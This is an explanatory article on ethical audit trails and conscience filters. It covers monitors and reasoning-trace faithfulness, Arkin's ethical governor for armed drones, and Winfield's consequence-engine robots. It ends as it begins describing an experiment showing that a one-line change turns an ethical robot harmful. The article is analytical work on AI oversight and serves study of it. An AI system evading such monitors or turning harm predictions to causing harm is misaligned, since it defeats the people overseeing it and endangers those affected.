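# Ethical Audit Trails and Conscience Filters for AI Decisions

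## What an ethical audit trail and a conscience filter are

An ethical audit trail is a time-ordered record of an AI system's inputs, actions and stated reasons. People keep it so they can review the system's conduct against ethical standards. A conscience filter is a component that judges a proposed action or output on moral grounds and can block it, change it or pass it to a human before it takes effect. Researchers worked on both first for robots and later for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Many current systems are agents, which take a series of actions, such as using software tools or moving a robot, to reach a goal.

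Both mechanisms need a standard, usually an ethical protocol. This is a written set of rules, a policy or a list of principles that a filter or a reviewer uses to assess conduct.

Some related terms have other meanings. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of AI systems to undergo independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout their lifecycle. This is much broader than keeping a log, though a log can supply part of the evidence. *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (Wu, 2025) uses "audit trail" for a record of what developers do while they build a model, whereas an ethical audit trail covers the system once it is running.

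### One decision, from request to effect

Suppose a clinic runs an AI assistant that can open patient records and send email. The personnel office of a patient's employer writes that she is due back at work on Monday and asks the clinic to forward her file. The patient has signed a consent form that allows the clinic to release only a fitness-for-work certificate.

1. *Input.* The assistant receives the message, plus whatever else the software supplies: the sender's address, the clinic's instructions, perhaps the consent form.
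2. *Reasoning.* The model writes a reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, which is the text it produces while working towards an answer. The trace might note that the patient is returning to work, that the employer needs her file and that the file is in a certain folder.
3. *Proposed action.* The model issues a command to the email program, with an address and an attachment. Nothing has left the clinic yet.
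4. *Effect.* The email program carries out the command. The employer now has her diagnosis, and nobody can take it back.

The natural place for a filter is between the third and fourth steps, when the attachment and the address are both known and the harm can still be avoided. A filter could also reject the request at the first step. This would use fewer resources but rely on less information, because the assistant might still have sent only the certificate.

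A log can record every step: the message, the reasoning trace, the command, the filter's decision and the rule behind it, and the delivery receipt. If it recorded only the last step, an investigator would learn that the file went to the employer but not whether the assistant had misread the consent form or had never opened it.

### The choices that separate designs

The first choice is whether to check an action before or after it happens. A check beforehand can prevent harm, but it has to be quick and rely on the facts at hand. A later review cannot recall the email, but the reviewer can take a week, compare the case with hundreds of similar ones, and find out what the employer did with the file. A monitor is the person or model that reads the record. Some monitors read it live, early enough that an alarm may still stop the action.

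Designers also have to decide whether the model or a separate component makes the judgement. Training the model to refuse improper requests requires no extra component, but if the model produces a bad plan because it misread the situation, it may approve the plan for the same reason. A separate component is easier to test, replace and log, but it can use only the information designers send it. If they don't send it the consent form, it cannot check consent.

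The standard can come from fixed rules or from learned judgement. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), a position paper by philosophers and engineers, compares the two. People settle fixed rules before deployment, and engineers can sometimes prove that a program obeys them by checking a formal requirement against every possible run. But general moral guidance is abstract, and a program needs it translated into one narrow reading, with any common sense spelled out. In one design the paper describes, an agent ranks principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property" and picks the action that violates the ranking least. The agent relies on an outside source to identify which principles each action touches. For the clinic, that would be the hard part, because it means recognising that an ordinary email to a personnel office is a breach of confidence.

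A filter can also learn its judgement from examples. The same paper describes a program that received pairs of actions, one more ethical than the other, with whole-number scores for features such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy, and derived a general preference rule from them. A learned filter may cope better with unforeseen situations, but it is hard to certify. Charisi and colleagues also doubt that it avoids the choice of a moral theory, because someone still has to select the features. For example, a program that receives only the consequences of actions cannot consider motives. They suggest combining the methods, such as fixed rules wherever someone could die and learned preferences for questions of autonomy.

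Language models have made a third option practical, in which a model reads a policy in ordinary prose and applies it to the case. The model often works as a classifier, sorting inputs into categories, usually "allowed" and "not allowed". A clinic could change such a policy in an afternoon, but it could be much less sure how the model would interpret the new wording.

A filter that flags an action must also determine what happens next. If it blocks the email, the patient won't have the certificate on Monday. If it revises the action, the email goes out with the certificate but without the file. If it escalates the decision, a records officer decides, provided one is on duty and has time.

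Finally, a log can record only events, or reasons as well. Reasons help an investigator tell a wrong rule from a wrong fact. They are also less trustworthy than events, because a reasoning trace is more text from the same model and may not match the computation that produced the answer. How closely it matches is called its faithfulness. Charisi and colleagues argue that a system may weigh a million features while a readable explanation has room for a handful, so the explanation is at best "a partially inaccurate simplification". A related property is monitorability, which is how well a given monitor can detect a given kind of conduct from the record it receives. An unfaithful trace can still be good enough to catch some kinds of misconduct.

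Fuller logs also have disadvantages. The clinic's log may become a second copy of the patient's file, which needs the same protection as the first. CSIRO's *Audit trail*, an entry in the Australian science agency's catalogue of design patterns for AI, lists slower performance and extra development effort as drawbacks, and accountability and conformity with regulation as benefits. Operators who fear that someone may edit the log afterwards can make it tamper-evident, so that a reviewer can detect later changes even if the design doesn't prevent them.

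### The four outcomes of a check

A yes-or-no check has four possible outcomes, whatever its design. Suppose the clinic's assistant handles 1,000 requests to send records, 100 of which break the clinic's rules, and the filter flags 125 requests.

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches the rules (100) | 80 true alarms | 20 misses |
| Acceptable (900) | 45 false alarms | 855 correct passes |

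Recall is the share of real violations that the filter flags, here 80 / (80 + 20), or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that it wrongly flags, here 45 / (45 + 855), or 5%. Both rates are needed to judge a filter, because one that blocked every request would have 100% recall but also a 100% false-positive rate, and the clinic would stop using it. Most filters have a threshold, and setting it to catch more violations also tends to flag more acceptable actions. When violations are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. The same two rates apply to a monitor that reads logs after the event.

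A filter that escalates every doubtful case to a human may make very few errors itself, because the human decides the hard cases. A fair evaluation therefore has to report how many cases the filter escalated and how well the humans decided them.

Filling in the table also requires knowing which 100 requests were breaches. This is easy enough with a consent form on file, but on many moral questions people disagree about what counts as a breach. Charisi and colleagues discuss a proposal for an "ethical Turing test", in which a system and an ethicist resolve the same dilemmas and the system passes if its choices are close enough to the ethicist's. The test yields a score, but it defines correct answers by one ethicist's judgement, and another ethicist might have produced a different table.

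### Why the two are often proposed together

The two are worth pairing because each covers a weakness of the other. A filter can block an improper action before it happens, but it gives no sign when it misses one. The 20 improper emails in the example look like any other sent mail, and only a record lets someone find them later, calculate the filter's recall and fix the rule. A record alone prevents nothing, except perhaps by making operators more careful.

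Charisi and colleagues proposed a closer connection between two existing ideas, the ethical governor (a rule-checker that the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed for armed robots) and the ethical black box (a robot's counterpart to an aircraft's flight recorder). They argued that the black box should record the governor's internal state, so that an investigator could step through the robot's ethical reasoning in the moments before an accident and see why it chose wrongly. The aim was both to settle who was accountable and to correct the robot's ethics so that the same accident would not happen again. They also imagined a standard markup language for a machine's ethical rules, so that a regulator could read them directly.

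The paper calls for research on which data the recorder should store, how often and over what time window, and how to keep the data private. It also expects lawyers to meet resistance, since manufacturers may regard how a robot reasons about ethics as proprietary. The promise that an investigator will discover exactly why a robot erred is most plausible for a governor made of explicit rules, because its internal states correspond to conditions a person can read. If the governor is a neural network, its internal state is a very long list of numbers, and the investigator must again rely on the simplified explanations that the paper treats as untrustworthy.

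Pairing a conscience filter with an audit trail does not help when both depend on the same faulty input. If the clinic's address book lists the employer as the patient's insurer, the filter approves the email and the log shows a routine message to an insurer.

### Ternary Moral Logic, a scheme without a usable test

A combined filter and log is easy to sketch, and many schemes with names such as "conscience layer" or "moral trace log" are self-published without tests. Ternary Moral Logic, by the developer Lev Goukassian, is one of the more elaborate. His project site, *Ternary Moral Logic*, also cites a 2025 article of his in the journal *AI and Ethics*, so "self-published" does not fully describe his work.

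The scheme gives every decision one of three values: +1 to proceed, −1 to refuse, and 0 for a pause that Goukassian calls the Sacred Zero or Sacred Pause. Goukassian's *The Code That Could Save Lives* includes a sample program that computes a complexity score from factors such as the number of people affected, the potential for harm and whether anyone can undo the action. If the score is above 0.7, the program pauses. Otherwise, it checks for a violation of core principles and refuses if it finds one. Oddly, this means a request that is both complicated and plainly wrong gets a pause instead of a refusal.

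Under a rule called "No Log = No Action", an action cannot run unless a log entry for it exists. The software first writes an entry with the time, the decision value, the trigger, risk scores and the alternatives considered. It then computes a hash of the entry, a short fingerprint of its contents, and derives from the hash the key that unlocks the action. This addresses the worry that a system might act without leaving a record, but it also means that a failure in the logging system stops every action. Because the software seals the entry before the action runs, the entry cannot contain the result, and a reviewer would need a second entry for that.

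*Ternary Moral Logic* contradicts itself on the basic question of whether its pause stops the system. In one passage, the pause only records a hesitation, "never halting execution". Elsewhere on the same page, it stops the system until a human authorises it to resume. The first version is an audit trail with a flag in it and the second is a conscience filter that escalates, and a clinic would have to know which one it was installing.

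The only evaluation figures seem to be Goukassian's own. He reports a test on 1,000 moral scenarios, with results validated by 50 ethics researchers. Harmful decisions fell from 28% under a "traditional binary" system to 9%, and accuracy rose from 72% to 90%. In the article, he does not name the researchers, describe the baseline or explain how pauses were scored. For the new system, harmful and accurate decisions add up to 99%. If both are shares of the same 1,000 decisions, either the system hardly ever paused or nearly all its pauses were counted as accurate or harmful. If pauses counted as accurate, a system that paused on everything would have scored perfectly.

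The supporting material does not clear this up. The fall from 28% to 9% is a reduction of 68%. An older file list, *Ternary Moral Logic Framework*, gives the same figure for an evaluation report, but as a reduction in hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). The directory on the main site no longer lists the folder that held the report. Another project page, *The End of Invisible Decisions*, states without a source that 99% of harmful AI decisions leave no auditable trace, and it is hard to see how anyone could have counted them. Nobody outside the project appears to have published a test. The logging rule may well be worth building, but there is no good evidence yet that the scheme as a whole reduces harm.

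### Four questions for any scheme

Four questions bring out gaps of this kind, and they apply just as well to schemes with better evidence behind them.

A description of a filter or monitor has to list its inputs, such as the message, the reasoning trace, the command, or the consent form, because it can evaluate only what it receives.

Someone has to set the standard that a conscience filter applies. Charisi and colleagues name regulators, designers and users as possible sources of a system's ethical requirements, and warn that a product sold abroad carries the ethics of the society that made it. In the clinic's case, the patient, the employer and the health ministry might each write a different rule about the same file.

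Useful test results include the recall and false-positive rate, the cases tested, and who decided which cases were violations. They preferably come from someone other than the inventor.

Someone must be able to refuse to send an escalated email, and someone who reads the log must have the authority to change the rule or withdraw the system.

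## Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is a conscience filter for a robot's use of lethal force. Arkin and his students at the Georgia Institute of Technology published the design in 2009, with a prototype that ran in simulation. The governor's ethical protocol consists of the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops on a particular mission may or must fire. The project's web page, the Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)*, describes the aim as "an artificial conscience" for a robot.

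The name comes from James Watt's governor, a device that kept a steam engine running within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe their version as a "bolt-on" component between the robot's control software and its actuators, the parts that move the robot and release its weapons. The software proposes a response, ρ. If ρ belongs to the set of unethical lethal responses, the governor replaces it with the null response, ø, and the weapon does not fire. In the later account, the governor can also substitute an acceptable alternative.

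Because the governor is separate from the controller, designers can make the controller as crude as they like. In the simulations, the controller proposed attacking every enemy target it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

### From sensor data to a verdict

The governor's evidence generator first turns data into logical assertions that a logic program can use. It draws on the proposed response, the robot's perception of its surroundings, and mission data such as boundaries on a map. One assertion might be that the target is inside a kill zone (an area where the mission allows attacks) or close to a hospital. The assertions go onto an evidence blackboard, a shared store that the governor recomputes each time the controller proposes a response.

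A constraint interpreter then retrieves the active rules and tests them against the blackboard. The last part, the lethality permitter, is the gate between the controller and the actuators. If the interpreter sends it a suppression message, the permitter changes the action into a non-lethal one. In the prototype, this meant the robot carried on with its mission.

Each rule is a constraint with a fixed set of fields. The rule that protects cultural property looks like this:

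| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition (the other type is obligation) |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings for religion, art or science |
| Logical form | Target identified AND target close to a cultural landmark |

Another field, the classification, only determines the order in which the governor checks the rules. The interpreter uses the logical form, while the descriptions let the system report to a human which rule stopped the robot. Rules from the laws of war are stored in long-term memory and apply to every mission. Rules of engagement are stored in short-term memory because they change with the orders.

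The check starts only if a human has authorised lethal force and assumed responsibility for it, and if there is a military need. It then runs in this order:

1. *Identification.* The perception system attaches a degree of certainty to each target. If the figure is below a threshold that planners set before the mission, the robot holds its fire, though it may manoeuvre for a better look.
2. *Prohibitions.* Every active prohibition must come out false. A single true one suppresses the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot asks friendly forces to take a prisoner.
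3. *Obligations.* At least one active obligation must come out true. Otherwise the robot does not fire, even though nothing forbids it.
4. *Proportionality.* The governor looks for a weapon and a release position that keep harm to bystanders within a limit.

The third step is unusual because most filters allow any action their rules do not forbid. In the companion paper, *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue that killing must be more than permissible. A rule of engagement must require the attack, and a human must have accepted that rule beforehand.

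In the fourth step, the governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every release position that would destroy it. It discards positions that would break a prohibition, such as those whose blast would reach a hospital. For each remaining position it estimates what the designers call carnage, which combines casualties with damage to buildings, and it keeps the position with the lowest estimate. It then checks that estimate against a table that limits collateral damage by level of military necessity: none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. If the harm is over the limit, the governor repeats the search with a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is left it suppresses the attack.

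### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin's team demonstrated the algorithm with a simulated drone on a hunter-killer mission. The drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs, and the targets had a military necessity of 2.

In the first scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. They are inside a kill zone, the drone has identified them with confidence, and the controller orders an attack. The evidence generator also marks the target as close to a cultural landmark, because the mission data class the cemetery as one. Both conditions of the cultural-property rule now hold, so the prohibition applies and the permitter suppresses the attack. The governor reports which constraint was responsible.

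The simulated case is based on a real one. In September 2006 the Associated Press reported that the American military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The simulation therefore reproduces a decision that human commanders had already made. This is a sensible first test, but it doesn't show that the governor would do better than they did.

In the second scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a full apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and an obligation to engage enemy convoys does, so the governor goes on to the search. It rejects release positions for the GBU-12 that would damage the hospital, and it avoids the apartment building because damage there would exceed the limit. It then finds a position that spares both buildings. No position also spares the taxi, and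 the governor permits the strike even though the people in the taxi may die.

The governor worked as designed, because the laws of war, as Arkin reads them, excuse civilian harm that an attacker foresees but does not intend, provided it is proportionate to the military gain. "Permissible" therefore means that the action broke none of the rules loaded into the governor and kept expected civilian harm under a limit that someone had chosen. A strike in an empty desert would receive the same verdict as one expected to kill civilians within that limit. To distinguish the two, an ethical audit trail would need to record the estimated casualties and the level of military necessity as well as the verdict.

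The order of the search also affects which weapon is chosen. The algorithm tries the most effective weapon first and, as published, returns the first one that has an acceptable position. In the designers' sample figures for a small convoy, a GBU-12 is 90% effective and endangers non-combatants within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire is 20% effective and endangers them within 20 feet. The search would not have tried the Hellfire, which might have spared the taxi but would probably have failed to destroy the convoy. The algorithm therefore minimises harm only for the most effective weapon that stays under the limit, rather than across all the available weapons. Someone could defend that choice on military grounds, but it is a moral choice, and a reviewer reading the list of constraints would not find it because it is built into the search loop.

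### Who authorised the shot

Most of the governor's accountability comes from the components around it. When the governor suppresses an attack, it reports the violated constraint to the human operator and to the robot's planning software, which can look for another course of action. Changing the laws-of-war rules in long-term memory requires "two-key" permission, so one person alone cannot delete the protection for hospitals, for example.

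Arkin, Wagner and Duncan also designed a responsibility advisor, which records a human's acceptance of what the robot is about to do. Before a mission, the operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the last training, and a server verifies them. The operator then picks a mission that a commander has already approved. The screen shows each obligation to use force, one at a time and in plain language, with related cases from the news, and the operator must accept every one. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types his or her name to take responsibility.

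During the mission, people can override the governor's verdict in either direction. One operator can stop a permitted shot immediately, without giving reasons. To force a shot that the governor has forbidden, two people must send coded authorisation, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, and the operator must first read and tick off each rule that the shot would break. The system logs the override and notifies military lawyers and international authorities, partly in the hope that this will make people hesitate. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out the option to force a forbidden shot, so that the system can err only by not firing.

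Arkin and his colleagues had built only part of the advisor when they described it. In their feasibility test, an experimenter played a naive user and prepared two missions, one of them the cemetery case, and the advisor displayed the relevant obligations and prohibitions. The researchers left it to later experiments to test whether such warnings make real operators obey the laws of war more often.

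This record shows clearly who accepted which rule. It does not preserve the assertions the robot relied on when it fired, because the blackboard that held them changes with every cycle. The ethical black box that Charisi and colleagues wanted to connect to the governor would have to save a copy of those assertions.

Another component, the ethical adaptor, compares the damage the robot observes after an attack with the damage the governor predicted. If the observed damage exceeds the prediction by more than a threshold, the adaptor adds to a number called guilt. This number cannot fall during the mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor. As it rises, the adaptor disables the most destructive weapons first, and at the maximum it disables all weapons until humans have held a review.

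In a demonstration, a robot helicopter dropped a bomb after predicting no civilian casualties, and ground forces then found two dead non-combatants. The design tests the governor's predictions against events only by comparing predicted and actual casualties, which here depended on soldiers being near enough to count the dead. The design also assigns the robot less guilt on more important missions, so the same two deaths would restrict it less on a high-priority mission.

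### What the simulation left out

A rule-checker's decisions can only be as reliable as the perception behind them. In the simulation, the interpreter relied on a correct assertion that the target was close to a cultural landmark, rather than identifying the cemetery itself. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that accurate target discrimination is "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". Their design assumes that engineers will eventually achieve it.

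The governor requires positive evidence that a target is an enemy but not that the surroundings are clear, so some errors of perception are more dangerous than others. Doubt about the target itself is fairly safe, because the first step blocks an attack when confidence is below the threshold. But if the robot identifies the soldiers correctly and fails to recognise the cemetery, "close to a cultural landmark" is never added to the blackboard, so the prohibition is not triggered and the attack passes the second step. Similarly, a taxi that the sensors miss adds nothing to the estimate of carnage.

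The designers call the weapon statistics and the necessity table hypothetical, and they assigned the weights in the guilt calculation arbitrarily. This is reasonable in a proof of concept, but the decision to permit the strike on the convoy therefore depends on invented figures. The designers also describe the necessity of the targets inconsistently, as relatively low in the set-up and moderate in the account of the convoy.

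The scenarios also do not provide a recall or false-positive rate. Estimating these would require running the governor on many lawful and unlawful attacks with realistic sensor errors, and having military lawyers who were not involved in the design decide which attacks were lawful.

### Objections to the concept, and Arkin's replies

Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics who wants a ban on autonomous lethal targeting, focuses his criticism on perception. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he calls the governor a "back-end system" that relies on information from other systems that nobody has built yet. He argues that cameras and infrared sensors may establish that something is a human, but not much more.

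He thinks better sensors would not be enough, because a programmer also needs a definition of a civilian precise enough to turn into code. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. His example of a crude substitute is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering weapon that dives on radar signals that are not on its list of friendly ones. It cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

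The prototype's constraint interpreter is a logic interpreter that draws conclusions from assertions, so Sharkey overstates the system's limits when he writes that it has no inference engine. The interpreter can't, however, supply the common sense that he says the assertions would need.

Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim point that cause the least collateral damage, and the US military already has software for that. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, given the likely civilian deaths and a military advantage that may be doubtful. Sharkey thinks only an accountable commander who knows the situation can decide this.

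Arkin's search solves the easy problem, and the table of military necessity settles the hard one. But humans filled in the table before take-off, when nobody knew there would be a taxi. One could call this human control, since people chose the limits. Sharkey would presumably reply that a commander who settles on "low collateral damage" in the morning has not weighed the lives of the taxi's passengers.

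According to *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), rules of engagement are far from being specifications for a program. They mix legal limits with political, strategic and public-relations concerns, and soldiers often find them vague. Arkin and colleagues hold instead that the laws of war and the rules of engagement state what they require and forbid clearly enough to be encoded in fairly simple logic. Yet Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* puts turning international protocols into a form that machines can use first on a list of "daunting problems remaining". To encode the cemetery rule, for example, somebody has to decide how many metres count as "close".

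Arkin's main reply is that armed robots should be compared with human soldiers. He cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated non-combatants (including by damaging property needlessly). Fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour. A robot has no anger or wish for revenge, and it does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when in doubt.

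In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin calls the governor one of several "baby-steps" and does not claim it is ready for the field. He expects robots to do better than soldiers, starting in narrow, well-defined situations, but "not soon and not easily". He considers a ban premature but supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards.

The survey shows that the human baseline is poor, but not that a robot would beat it, because the two fail in different ways. A robot without anger won't kill for revenge, but it could still mistake a wedding for a gathering of troops. Nobody has measured how often a robot with a governor would make that kind of mistake. Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, also objects that the "better than humans" test rests on a controversial and essentially consequentialist morality, one that judges conduct by its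 results. Someone who believes that a person must make the decision to kill could accept all of Arkin's forecasts and still reject the robot.

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011) concludes that existing attempts to handle robot morality by algorithm are misleading and dangerous, and fail to address the moral problems they are supposed to solve. He criticises the metaphor of the governor in particular, because the design "overlooks a fundamental clash of interests". He told Reisener and Lehr (2012) that one would have to be talking about an alternative universe for autonomous war robots to be defensible, a remark that became the title of their interview, *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*.

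The design has a conflict of interest. The owner of a steam engine wanted Watt's governor to work, because a runaway engine was bad for the owner too. An army that deploys an armed robot wants to win, and it also writes the rules of engagement, sets the certainty thresholds and holds the override keys. The people in the taxi have no say in any of these. Sending override notices to international authorities is a partial safeguard, since it involves someone outside the chain of command. But a commander who rates a target at level 5 from the start doesn't need an override, and the table allows high collateral damage at that level.

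Matthias had described a "responsibility gap", in which it is unjust to blame people for what a learning machine does because they could neither predict nor control it. Sparrow had argued that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because nobody could fairly be held responsible for their war crimes. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan reply that their governor consists of readable rules that do not change during a mission, and that a named human accepts each obligation.

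This answer works for the rules. If the robot bombs a hospital because someone deleted the rule about hospitals, the records should identify that person. The answer is much less convincing for errors of perception, such as when the operator accepted "engage enemy convoys" and the sensors misidentified a line of ambulances as an enemy convoy. Arkin holds that a human must always bear ultimate responsibility. The advisor records who that person is but gives them no control over the sensors.

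Sharkey's last complaint is about vocabulary. He borrows the term "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who used it for program labels that describe what the programmer hopes for. He counts "ethical governor" as one example and "guilt" as another, because the guilt variable works like a thermostat and "weapons disabler" would be a more honest name. Arkin and colleagues say in a footnote that their robot feels no guilt. The two sides agree about the mechanism but disagree about whether the words will mislead generals and legislators. Sharkey's worry seems fair, since the project advertised an artificial conscience.

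### Later uses of the design

Nothing in Arkin's own account indicates that the US military adopted the governor. He told Communications of the ACM, a computing society's magazine, that the Army had given him $300,000 over three years, far less than his earlier defence grants. He said researchers get "little or no feedback" after handing in such a project, and that anyone who wanted to know about the Defense Department's plans would have to ask the department.

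The architecture had more success as a general pattern. Arkin intended it for other kinds of robot from the start, and in an interview with Robohub, a robotics news site, he described an "intervening Ethical Governor" for healthcare that helps manage a relationship between two people, such as a patient and a caregiver. This task is considerably different. The military governor checks only the actions its own robot proposes, and it can draw on treaties and written orders, whereas no treaty sets out how a caregiver should speak to a patient. Arkin and colleagues expected care settings to need deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation and permission that supports deeper reasoning than the drone's simple true-or-false rules.

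Other researchers kept a separate check before action but changed how it works. Alan Winfield's robots simulate the consequences of each possible action. The later GRACE architecture is also a governor, but for AI agents in general.

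## Winfield's ethical robot and its black box recorder

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, has helped to design a conscience filter and an ethical audit trail for robots. The filter, called the consequence engine, simulates each action a robot could take and compares the outcomes for the robot and the people around it. The audit trail, called the ethical black box, records what a robot sensed and how it acted so that investigators can work out why an accident happened. He developed the two in separate projects with different colleagues.

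Arkin's governor needs a written prohibition for each kind of attack it must stop. The consequence engine has one general rule about harm and simulates possible actions to predict which would cause harm.

### Choosing by simulation

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a robot that carries a simulation of itself and its surroundings. The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can also work without it. Each cycle has four steps:

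1. The engine loads the current positions and headings of the robot and of anyone nearby.
2. It simulates each action the robot could take next and predicts the outcome for everyone.
3. An evaluator gives each outcome a danger score, such as 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into a hole.
4. A short piece of safety and ethics logic picks from the scored actions, and the controller carries out the choice.

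Suppose a woman is walking towards a hole in the ground and the robot has four possible actions. The paper scores them like this:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but she falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into her before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but she falls in |

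If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the logic selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action with the lowest danger score for the human. In this case the robot turns right and bumps into her, which an ordinary collision-avoidance rule would forbid.

The engine scores standing still like any other action, so the rule also covers harm through inaction. This matches Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. Winfield and colleagues do not claim that following part of Asimov's law makes a robot ethical in a sense an ethicist would accept.

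### One robot in danger, then two

The researchers tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Robot A had the engine. Robot H, which stood in for the human, could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole. A could save H by driving into its path, which would make H swerve away.

Robot A's own computer was too weak for the simulation, so the engine ran on a laptop. A camera-based tracking system supplied the positions. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so every half second the engine could test about 30 actions, simulating each one ten seconds into the future.

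In the first trial, A crossed the arena alone and avoided the hole every time. In the second, H headed for the hole, and A left its course, turned H away, and continued to its goal. This also worked every time, although the paper does not give the number of runs for either trial.

The third trial added a second stand-in, H2, and both stand-ins headed for the hole from the same distance. Over 33 runs, A rescued at least one of them in about 58% of runs, including 9% in which it rescued both. It rescued neither in about 42%.

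In one of these failures, the engine favoured neither robot, and A tried to save both but reached neither in time. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, explains that the engine decides again every half second, so A can abandon a rescue it has begun. In one filmed run, A could easily have reached H2 but dithered until both had fallen in. The successes depended largely on chance. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so the engine sometimes detected one danger slightly earlier and A set off to deal with it.

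Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis, not an engineering one. That is reasonable, but the missing rule doesn't fully explain the result. A failed partly because it didn't commit to a decision, which is an engineering problem. If A had chosen by coin toss, which would have treated both robots alike, and then stuck to the outcome, it would probably have saved one of them more often.

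The experiment also made prediction easy. The engine predicted that H would continue in a straight line at the same speed, and it refreshed its data often enough that small deviations had little effect. The map of the arena was fixed in advance, so A could not have responded to a new obstacle or a second hole. H always swerved, but a real pedestrian might stop, step around the robot or push it aside.

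*An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) later tested the same idea on a humanoid robot, with a second humanoid standing in for the person in danger. It calls the added component an Ethical Layer and reports four experiments in which this layer enabled the first robot to keep the second from harm.

### What model checking proved

Even a long set of runs covers only some of the situations a robot could meet. In model checking, a program explores every state that a formal model of the system can reach and tests whether a stated property always holds. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied this method to a consequence engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*.

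Their checker works on Java programs, so they rewrote the engine in Java. The new version has a list of who takes priority, with humans ahead of the robot, and a table of how bad each outcome is. It first keeps only the actions with the lowest total harm to humans, then narrows these to the ones with the lowest harm to the robot. Ordinary software then picks the remaining action that brings the robot closest to its goal.

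An exhaustive search needs a finite world, so the researchers replaced the arena with a grid of five by five squares, with the hole in the centre. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The search gave these results:

- The robot always reached its goal.
- The researchers could not prove that the humans never fell in. In some states the hole lay between the robot and a human, and the robot could not cross it.
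- If a human was in danger and the robot had a safe path to that human, the human never fell in. This held for both humans.
- A second tool, which calculates probabilities, showed that human 1 never fell in and that human 2 did so with a probability of 0.71875.

The last figure comes mostly from the set-up. The robot could not detect danger until a human had moved, so it first moved to the safe square nearest its goal, in the far corner. From there, the hole blocked its way to human 2. Dennis and colleagues note that the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares.

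Still, the quirk points to a weakness that the paper lists among the engine's limits. The engine evaluates one action at a time, so it can approve a harmless move that leaves the robot unable to help a moment later. Human 2 could fall in most of the time even though the engine followed all its rules.

The researchers then checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in, the human collides with something, or the robot does. In all 65,536 cases, the engine selected an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole only when it predicted the same for every other action.

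This is a strong result, but it covers only the engine's choice given the simulator's predictions. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the human will stop in time, the engine can let her fall without violating the theorem. The proof also applies only to the Java version, not to the program that ran the e-pucks, which combined several considerations into a weighted score.

A proof also cannot show that the priorities are right. Any harm to a human outranks any harm to the robot, so the engine would drive the robot into the hole to avoid gently bumping a person. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot yet express an exception for such cases. The language also treats an outcome as equally bad in every context, which they consider too simple for many situations, such as when a home robot has to weigh privacy against a duty to report.

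### One changed line

The consequence engine predicts harm to avoid it, but the same predictions are useful to someone who wants to cause harm. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. The red robot played a human in a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two places on the floor, one correct and one incorrect, served as buttons and replaced the cups. Only the blue robot, the assistant, had information about which was correct.

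About once a second, the assistant predicted which button the human was heading for and simulated five options: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point at the left or right button. For each option it estimated where both robots would end up and gave each of them a desirability score:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

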